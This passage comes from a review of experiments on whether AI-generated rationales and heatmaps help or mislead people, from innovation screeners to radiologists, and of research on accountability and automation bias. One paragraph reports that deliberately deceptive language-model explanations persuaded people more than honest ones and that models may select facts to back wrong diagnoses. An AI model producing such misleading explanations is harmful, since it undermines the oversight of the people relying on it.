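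The team also tracked mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners engaged with the recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they saw a rationale. For subjective criteria, the 2024 version of *The Narrative AI Advantage* links more clicking to more agreement with GPT-4, particularly when screeners saw no rationale. Both results are correlations, and screeners who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to reject it.

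### How the conclusion changed

Early versions of the study measured whether screeners followed GPT-4, but not whether they were right to. The conference version added a measure of decision quality. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported that screeners made better decisions with GPT-4's help than without it, whether or not it gave rationales. Rationales made screeners follow GPT-4 more often but did not improve their decisions further. They also warned that rationales might lead screeners to reject unconventional projects with high potential.

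The newest version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reaches a more negative conclusion about rationales than earlier versions. It reports that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended rejection, including when it was wrong, so they turned down more projects that an expert panel would have advanced. All versions describe 228 screeners and 48 submissions, so the conclusion seems to have changed because of the analysis, not new data.

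Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* used four experts' judgments as the benchmark for correct decisions. Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, with or without its rationales, compared with 54% for screeners who could not see the recommendations. The rationales did affect which recommendations people followed. Screeners who saw them advanced fewer weak projects but also rejected more good ones, so they seem to have become stricter more than they became better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes.

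The researchers suggest that rejections were so persuasive because people tend to give negative information more weight than positive information, and because rejecting a project commits nobody to spending money on it. A ready-made case against a project makes rejection even easier. The researchers describe the rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". As a result, screeners correctly overrode GPT-4 in fewer cases.

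How much this matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A weak project that passes the first round may still fail in the second, but a good project that screeners reject is out of the competition. In fraud detection, an organisation may prefer staff to lean towards suspicion, and the researchers think rationales could be useful there.

Neither Wright nor Okoone reports how much wrongful rejections increased. The benchmark is also weaker than a diagnosis confirmed by a laboratory test, because four experts can be wrong about which projects deserve a chance.

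### Making the text more persuasive

Marusich's team tested whether a more persuasive rationale does more damage. They recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged from a table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other four judged whether a student would pass a course. For each task, one group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and the other three also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

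In the student dropout study, many people may have barely looked at the explanations. Here the text appeared word by word, and people could answer only once it was complete, so they had more reason to read it.

The team had predicted that more persuasive text would make people rely on GPT-4o more and judge less accurately, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed GPT-4o more often when they read a neutral rationale than when they saw only its prediction, and mildly persuasive text had a similar but borderline effect. Reliance declined with extremely persuasive text, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. That text also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment did not vary persuasiveness alone.

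The team also looked separately at right and wrong predictions, which was not part of their registered plan. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap seemed smaller for those who read rationales. The rate at which they followed wrong predictions rose at least as much as the rate at which they followed right ones.

This analysis was exploratory, so its result is a reason to run another experiment and not yet a firm finding. The unchanged accuracy adds little support. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so a five-point rise in both follow rates would have raised accuracy by only two points, which this experiment could easily have missed.

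Two other exploratory results count slightly against persuasive text. The share of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o was 30% among those who saw only a prediction, 31% with neutral text, 23% with mildly persuasive text and 24% with extremely persuasive text, but these differences were not statistically significant. People also took longest to decide after reading extremely persuasive text, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen.

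In all of these conditions, GPT-4o's explanations supported its own prediction. Danry and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Marusich and colleagues cite, found that deliberately deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This may be partly because deceptive explanations aren't limited to the facts. A language model used in a hospital may also invent or select facts to support a wrong diagnosis, even without any intent to deceive.

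Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read language models' explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Background knowledge may help. In a 2026 study that DHInsights describes, a language model's explanations made doctors' confidence better match whether they were right, but did not clearly improve accuracy.

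### Arguments that readers can test

In some tasks, a written rationale gives people something to check. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments in which Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues compared visual puzzles with law-school admission questions.

In one experiment, 27 people answered each visual puzzle three times: first alone, then after seeing the system's answer, and then after seeing either a written rationale or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation.

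In another experiment with similar puzzles, people who read rationales corrected 16.2% of the system's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the system's probability figures instead. In the first version of the paper, the team called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they changed the title and dropped the word "persuasion", because each group had only 20 people and the differences in correction rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

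The admission questions gave a very different result. Eighty people in four groups each answered ten questions with a system that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by human experts | 55.5% |
| Answer and rationale by a language model | 72.5% |

Only the people who read the model's rationales did better than the system itself. They corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 35.0% for people who saw probabilities. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that people who read rationales accepted about 89% of the system's right answers, while people who saw probabilities accepted about 55%. The rationales seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

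The difference between the tasks fits Fok and Weld's argument. If a rationale attributes a particular flaw to an argument, the reader can look for it in the passage. To check a written account of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, which may take as much work as solving the puzzle. But the model and the style of explanation also changed between the experiments, so the task may not be the only cause.

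Bansal's participants also answered admission-test questions, but his team's well-written arguments for wrong answers misled them. A language model wrote the rationales in Cohen's experiment, and its arguments for wrong answers may have contained flaws that readers could find. If so, readers benefited partly because those arguments were weak.

### Showing the evidence

A system can also show people the documents behind its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use such documents when they also have a written explanation. They asked 208 online workers to assess verdicts by Qwen2.5-14B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download, on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The model judged each claim from two documents.

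All participants saw the verdict and a number showing how certain the system was, and they could click to open both documents. The accompanying text varied. It either argued for the verdict, explained why the system was certain or uncertain (for example, because the documents disagreed), or only repeated the verdict and the number. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

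Participants rated the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whichever text they saw. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. This would not protect them from a wrong verdict with an explanation that seemed good. They also found the explanations less helpful when the system was wrong or less certain, which is when they most needed help.

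*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* draws on this same experiment for its finding that people who relied more on a system used the evidence less.

Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment did not measure how much access to them improves decisions. In Warren's first three pilot sessions, the team asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the system. The team then changed the question to whether to use the system's verdict and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People who have the evidence and enough time may hardly need a recommendation, but doctors and analysts often have too little time to read everything.

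In an earlier experiment that Warren's team reviews, people relied less on wrong answers when the system listed its sources, although they opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, and Warren's team suspects that the credibility of these sources influenced people more than their contents did. A system that cites weak sources might gain credibility in the same way. To avoid this effect, Warren's team left out the names of the sources, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were.

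### Stronger models

These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B. Newer models write better and make fewer mistakes, and these two changes have different consequences.

A model's recommendations are safer to follow when it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 70% of 1,000 cases and people accept 60% of its wrong recommendations, or 180 in total. If a newer model is right in 95% of cases, they accept only 45 wrong recommendations, even if its better prose leads them to accept 90% of the wrong ones. A rationale that raises the acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by the same number of percentage points is also more likely to do good overall with the newer model. It does net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one with the older model, or more than 19 times as harmful with the newer one.

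As models improve, their remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. People who rarely see a model fail have less reason to check it, and a model that writes better gives them fewer weak arguments to notice. Its rationales for wrong answers could then resemble the ones Bansal's team wrote by hand more than the ones that helped Cohen's participants.

Stronger models do not perform better on every task. Marusich and colleagues gave their prompts to newer models, compared the predictions and text with GPT-4o's, and concluded that a new experiment would probably have similar results. A table of facts about a student's family, health and study habits does not contain enough information to determine whether the student will pass, however capable the model is. Many early decisions about projects or patients are also made with too little information to determine the outcome. In these cases, a newer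 model might write a much more convincing rationale for a recommendation that is only slightly more likely to be right.

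## Explanations shown to clinicians

Most of the experiments comparing advice with and without explanations used lay people, whose mistakes harmed nobody. Clinicians know their subject and are used to weighing several kinds of evidence, so they might be better than lay people at catching a wrong recommendation. Medicine also has the most experiments with professionals. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 experiments that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with a system. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

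### When the model is biased

Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician judge two patients without a model, three with ratings from an accurate model and three with ratings from a deliberately biased model. Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgments. The table shows changes in accuracy from that level, in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Accurate model | Biased model |
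|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Ratings and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, adding heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost. That could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps also added only a small benefit with the accurate model.

The Hospitalist reports that most of the harm from biased ratings came from false alarms, with clinicians more often diagnosing a disease that the patient did not have. The 82-year-old man with swollen ankles would have been an obvious candidate for a false pneumonia diagnosis if his clinicians had used the model that rated pneumonia by age.

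*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a different remedy on 259 clinicians, withholding predictions that might mislead them. This reduced the harm overall, but clinicians missed more diagnoses. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' true diagnoses, which a hospital would not know, and added some errors to make the choice more realistic.

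### What a clinician must know to read a heatmap

Jabbour's team had meant the faults in the heatmaps to be obvious and expected clinicians to disregard the ratings. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating", which requires more than being able to locate the lungs.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient's collarbones and spine highlighted beside a high rating for pneumonia. She first has to know that the colours mark what influenced the rating, not where the disease is. She then has to recognise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, which is easy, but she may still dismiss the highlight as a harmless glitch unless she knows that models can learn shortcuts. Bones look different in old people, so a model can estimate a patient's age from them and rate pneumonia by age alone. Even if she works this out, she has to set the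 rating aside and make the diagnosis herself.

Medical training helps a clinician with the anatomy and the diagnosis, but not necessarily with the rest of an explanation. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, with a median age of 34. Clinicians who work with images all day might have understood the heatmaps better.

Even a highlight in the right place shows only which part of an image the system used, not which feature within it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the system used it. But the same patch might contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark that happened to accompany melanomas in the training images, and the system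 might have used that instead.

Different explanations also expose different mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used several kinds of explanation while judging how far a cancer had spread. One kind let them spot mistakes about individual tumours, but not judge how the system got from the tumours to a stage. They most trusted the kind that resembled their own clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort.

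### Right and wrong advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1) choice. A simulated system recommended a best choice two thirds of the time and a poor one otherwise.

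Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others with an empty one that cited only the patient's diagnosis codes as their basis. A third kind listed the four items from the patient's history that had counted most, and a fourth gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for people who can't sleep. Clinicians working alone averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
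|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Overall, the clinicians scored 0.356 both with and without the system, although accepting every recommendation would have given them 0.667. Right advice did not help them significantly, whatever the explanation. They were harmed by wrong advice and scored lowest when the explanation showed items from the history. This was the only one of the four kinds of wrong advice that was significantly worse than working alone. But the difference between that explanation and none was not significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that the items themselves caused the harm.

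Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which made it hard for clinicians to learn when to trust the system. The screen also listed four other drugs, which were reasonable even when the main recommendation was poor. Prescribing for depression involves much trial and error, so some low scores may reflect honest disagreement with the specialists.

Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each examined eight X-rays and then saw simulated advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians got local explanations, which apply to one image. These were boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The others got global explanations, which are meant to convey how the system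 works in general. These showed a typical X-ray of the recommended diagnosis next to the patient's.

When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the boxes and 85.3% with the typical X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct only 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and agreed with it sooner, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on advice without verifying it.

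Nobody saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. Expert radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand, including those for the wrong diagnoses, much as Bansal's team wrote good arguments for wrong answers. The typical X-rays gave physicians little reason to doubt the advice because they always illustrated the recommended diagnosis. The similar cases in Chen's study came with their true answers, which could contradict the model.

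*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a system's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Adding the heatmap did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda's team tried to design explanations that show why an area of an image affects a system's diagnosis, as well as where that area is. They trained a system to recognise the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Its explanation names the features it has found and marks where they are, so a dermatologist can check whether each one is really there.

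Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of an AI system that explains its melanoma diagnoses on 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 images with the system's predictions alone, then the same images with explanations as well. Their average accuracy, giving melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

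The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can check them. But everyone saw the explanations second, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the images again. The average also doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. The dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the system or when a mole was complex, which the team takes as a sign of greater mental effort. Similarly, people in Spillner's student dropout study took longer when the system contradicted them.

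### Students, trainees and specialists

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. They gave an answer, saw a heatmap and answered again. They then saw the system's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The system was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

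| Participants and advice | Accuracy before advice | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, system right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, system wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, system right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, system wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap alone brought little or no benefit. On X-rays that showed an abnormality, it significantly lowered accuracy across all participants, from 65.9% to 57.6%. The diagnosis then raised accuracy to 72.4%. When the system was wrong, students' accuracy fell by about ten points over the two steps and radiographers' by about four, but these losses were not statistically significant.

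Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of the heatmaps and radiographers after 14.3%, a significant difference. Both groups trusted the system less by the end, which was appropriate. The accuracy figures are a poor guide to hospital work, though, because more than 40% of the participants used their phones, and many images were probably hard to judge on a small screen.

Wrong suggestions seemed to mislead trainees far more than trained clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 21 participants, about half of whom had finished their medical training, reviewed children's records. In some cases, software underlined sentences that matched the official criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while trained clinicians were right 67% of the time. When the suggestion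 was right, trainees were right 69% of the time and trained clinicians 56%. No participant saw more than one wrong suggestion, so a few decisions could have changed these percentages a great deal. The study also had no group that saw the suggestion without the underlining.

Like the trained clinicians, experienced radiologists had an advantage. They resisted more of the wrong mammogram ratings, which came without reasons. But expertise can also change which explanations are useful. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the advice was right, boxes were more helpful than typical X-rays to radiologists only if the system reported low confidence, and to other physicians only if it reported high confidence.

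In Jacobs's experiment, knowing about machine learning did not help clinicians choose better drugs. Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. The extremely familiar group rated the recommendations as more useful but chose worse drugs. The system was better than the clinicians, so ignoring it led to worse choices, but the link between familiarity and these choices is only a correlation.

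### Doctors advised by language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how the form of an explanation affects specialists. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms:

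- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy compared with working alone.

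In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the reasoning seems to have helped radiologists mainly by leading them to accept more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses. When GPT-4 was right, they accepted its diagnosis 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the single diagnosis. When it was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis. The reasoning was better in these cases only when compared with the list, whose first diagnosis radiologists accepted 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. These results give little support to the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

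The step-by-step reasoning also gave radiologists more correct answers to accept, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with it and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The team therefore looked separately at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists were right in 94.0% of these with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. But across all cases, radiologists still did better with the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped.

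Physicians are willing to change their minds after consulting an AI model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered four questions and could revise each answer after reading GPT-4's response or chatting with it. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

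Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Goh and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong advice or answers without reasons, so the trial cannot show whether the physicians would have rejected mistaken advice. ChatGPT did sometimes give such advice when the team repeated the prompts in May 2024, recommending an urgent stress test, the same wrong answer that most of the physicians had given at first.

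Access to a good model does not always help physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews another randomized trial, in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Training in the use of AI does not fully protect physicians from its mistakes either. In a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had this training.

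In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested advice that changes as the doctor and patient talk. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were chosen to be difficult. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened, displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their final three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

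The assistant also ran unseen during the other consultations, so the researchers could count how often physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant on their own. They did so 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% when the assistant was visible. The difference was not statistically significant, but it could still reflect substantial overreliance.

At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker. Cusacovich and colleagues also barred physicians from using other diagnostic aids, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a clinic where doctors can look things up. Because the assistant always gave reasons with its suggestions, the study can't show what effect the reasons had.

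### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations can make clinicians more confident in a diagnosis without making it more accurate. Chanda and colleagues (2024) found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it explained its predictions. This is useful only if their confidence also drops when the system is wrong. In the autism study, clinicians' confidence was high whether the software was right or wrong. Leroy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which explanations raised clinicians' confidence but not their accuracy.

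Confidence can also stay the same while accuracy falls. Clinicians in Jacobs's study chose worse drugs after wrong advice but rated their confidence at 3.62 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.67 when they worked alone. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones, so they may have sensed some of the problems without acting on them. In the chest X-ray experiment, the kind of explanation affected how quickly physicians accepted advice but had no clear effect on their confidence or on how useful they found it.

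### Systems in use with real patients

All of these experiments used written cases, stored images or simulated patients. The large trials with real patients ask whether clinicians do better with a system than without one, and do not compare explained with unexplained recommendations. The strongest results in *Augmentation or erosion?* come from systems that help clinicians find something in an image:

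- In a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44%.
- In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with a system's help and 40.4% without it.

Neither trial measured deaths from cancer. Still, the colonoscopy system has an advantage over many explanations because it points the doctor to a spot in the bowel, where they can examine the tissue directly.

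Long-term use of a system may weaken the skills doctors need for this kind of checking. One study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without a system's help before and after it came into routine use. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other things may have changed over the same period, so the system was not necessarily the cause.

A model can also perform poorly in hospitals without anyone at the bedside noticing. Independent researchers tested a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after hospitals had begun using it. It scored 0.63 at separating patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor can notice that one warning contradicts what she sees in a patient, but an explanation of that warning can't show her whether the warnings are reliable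 in general. That requires comparing the warnings with the outcomes of many patients.

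## Having to answer for the decision

Almost nobody in the experiments described so far had to defend an answer to another person. The doctor treating the breathless 82-year-old does, and she knows this before she opens his X-ray. That may lead her to check the blood results more carefully, but it may also lead her to look for the answer that is easiest to defend. This could be the system's answer, since it already comes with reasons.

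### Careful thought, conformity and self-defence

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began studying accountability in the early 1980s, assumes that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his 1985 essay on the subject, he pictured the decision-maker as a kind of politician, to complement the usual picture of someone processing information alone. He expected different forms of accountability to have widely different effects.

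In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others the exonerating evidence. People gave too much weight to whatever they read first, unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence did not help, presumably because they had already formed an impression.

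Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) later asked students for their opinions on political questions and saw three reactions to accountability. Students who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved their own opinions closer to that person's. Those who did not know the person's views thought in a more balanced way and anticipated objections. Those who had already committed to an opinion focused on defending it.

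In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

- has not revealed its own view
- wants an accurate answer
- cares about how they reached the answer more than about which answer it is
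- knows the subject reasonably well
- has a legitimate reason to ask

A senior colleague on the morning round could meet all five conditions. A manager who has told staff to follow the system meets fewer, because the doctor knows which answer the manager wants. If someone asks about her decision after she has ordered antibiotics, she may only come up with better arguments for them.

More careful thought does not always improve judgment. In another 1989 experiment, by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted students' grades from a useful fact, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant ones. People who expected to justify their predictions let the irrelevant facts influence them more. A doctor who has to justify a decision might similarly try to consider every factor in a system's explanation, including the irrelevant ones.

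Professionals also respond to what their colleagues will accept. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study of staff at several advertising agencies, used a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led the staff to stress information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Answering for the method or the result

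A hospital could ask a doctor how she reached her diagnosis or whether her patient recovered. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) calls the first process accountability and the second outcome accountability. A single outcome is a poor measure of a decision, because a patient might recover while taking antibiotics he did not need or die after the right treatment.

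Most laboratory evidence favours process accountability. In experiments that Patil and colleagues review, people who answered for their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. One proposed reason is that being judged on results causes enough stress to make thinking rigid. Another is that people who are asked about their method pay attention to the steps, while a demand for accuracy gives them no guidance on how to achieve it.

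*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex ones where the clues had to be interpreted together. Diagnosis often resembles the complex tasks, because a shadow on an X-ray means something different when the patient also has swollen ankles.

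The effects of accountability may also change over time. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) lists many harms that researchers have attributed to outcome accountability (having to answer for results), including less complex thinking and poorer attention. But in its own experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and their lead grew as the tournament went on. The forecasters could learn from regular results, whereas an emergency doctor finds out what happened to her patients only if someone tells her.

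Outcome accountability can also make people reject good advice. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who were held accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use a formula the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can motivate people to look for better methods than the established ones. But the formula was hard to beat, and those who abandoned it did worse. The same motivation would lead users to underrely on a system that outperforms them.

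Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people who had to justify how they made decisions didn't know what their evaluator regarded as a good process, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually know what their evaluator expects. If a hospital treats following the system as good practice, a doctor can meet that standard by following it, so process accountability encourages conformity.

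How an evaluator asks about a decision may also matter. "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" suggests respect, while a demand to justify the decision can suggest distrust. Patil and colleagues suspect that some of the apparent advantage of process accountability came from the friendly interviews that experimenters promised in those conditions.

### Accountability and wrong recommendations

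*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested how accountability affects people's use of automated advice. Students did a simulated flight task, like the one in Skitka's NASA study, with an aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events the aid didn't announce and followed fewer wrong instructions. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), these students had to justify their strategies as well as their results, and their overall performance also improved. An earlier conference paper by the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), had reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or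 performance.

In the simple model of checking, accountability makes a mistake worse for the person who makes it, so checking becomes more worthwhile. The students could easily check because accurate gauges were on the same screen. What they had to answer for also matters. A doctor whose managers mainly ask how many patients she sees in an hour has a reason to check less.

Skitka's team attributed the missed events to lapses in attention. The team thought students followed wrong instructions partly because they didn't consider the gauges and partly because they believed the aid had better judgment. Accountability could plausibly reduce the lapses without changing that belief. A doctor who thinks the system is the better diagnostician may feel that following it is the responsible choice.

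The results for professional pilots were less clear. In the 1998 simulator study in which pilots "remembered" cues that had not been there, Mosier and her colleagues told some pilots that they would have to justify their performance. This had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

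Airline pilots already answer to their employer and their passengers, so an experimenter's request to account for their decisions may have added little. The study was also small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected. The link between feeling accountable and checking more is only a correlation, and it may exist because conscientious pilots do both. If so, an airline could not get the same benefit by telling pilots they are accountable.

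*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of telling people that they are responsible for a decision. Participants chose suitable job applicants using a dashboard that displayed a system's recommendations. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who learned about possible errors checked the applicants' details more intensively and thought their decisions were better. Telling participants about their responsibility had neither effect.

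This is compatible with Skitka's result. Her students expected someone to ask them about their work, and a sentence telling people they are responsible doesn't create that expectation. The warning about errors may have worked because it gave people a reason to check. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but checking may not have caused the better choices, since better judges of applicants may also check more. An organisation that only reminds its staff that "the final decision is yours" has little reason to expect more checking.

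### The moral buffer

A system can also make people feel less responsible. Cummings calls this a moral buffer, a psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. Her main medical example is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to estimate how severely ill patients are and whether further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend it only for consultation. But Cummings argues that if its recommendations have been right for years, overworked staff may come to treat them as the default and tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off life support.

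Older findings support parts of this argument. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority told people to give electric shocks to another person, who was in fact an actor. Cummings reports that 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and 70% refused when the victim was present. Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 computer science students and found that the students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Research on "social loafing" shows that people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. Cummings suggests that a computer may act as another member of the group, and recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision.

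None of these studies measured whether a recommendation makes doctors or soldiers feel less responsible, so the moral buffer is a hypothesis about how the findings fit together. The best direct support comes from Skitka's flight task, where students who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors, but this was also a correlation.

An explanation could make people feel either more or less responsible for a decision. A list of the patient's failing organs might remind staff that they are deciding about a person, but it might also give them something official to write in the notes. According to Cummings, even small design choices matter. She objects to a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because she thinks it makes planning lethal strikes feel too much like a game.

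### A ready-made justification

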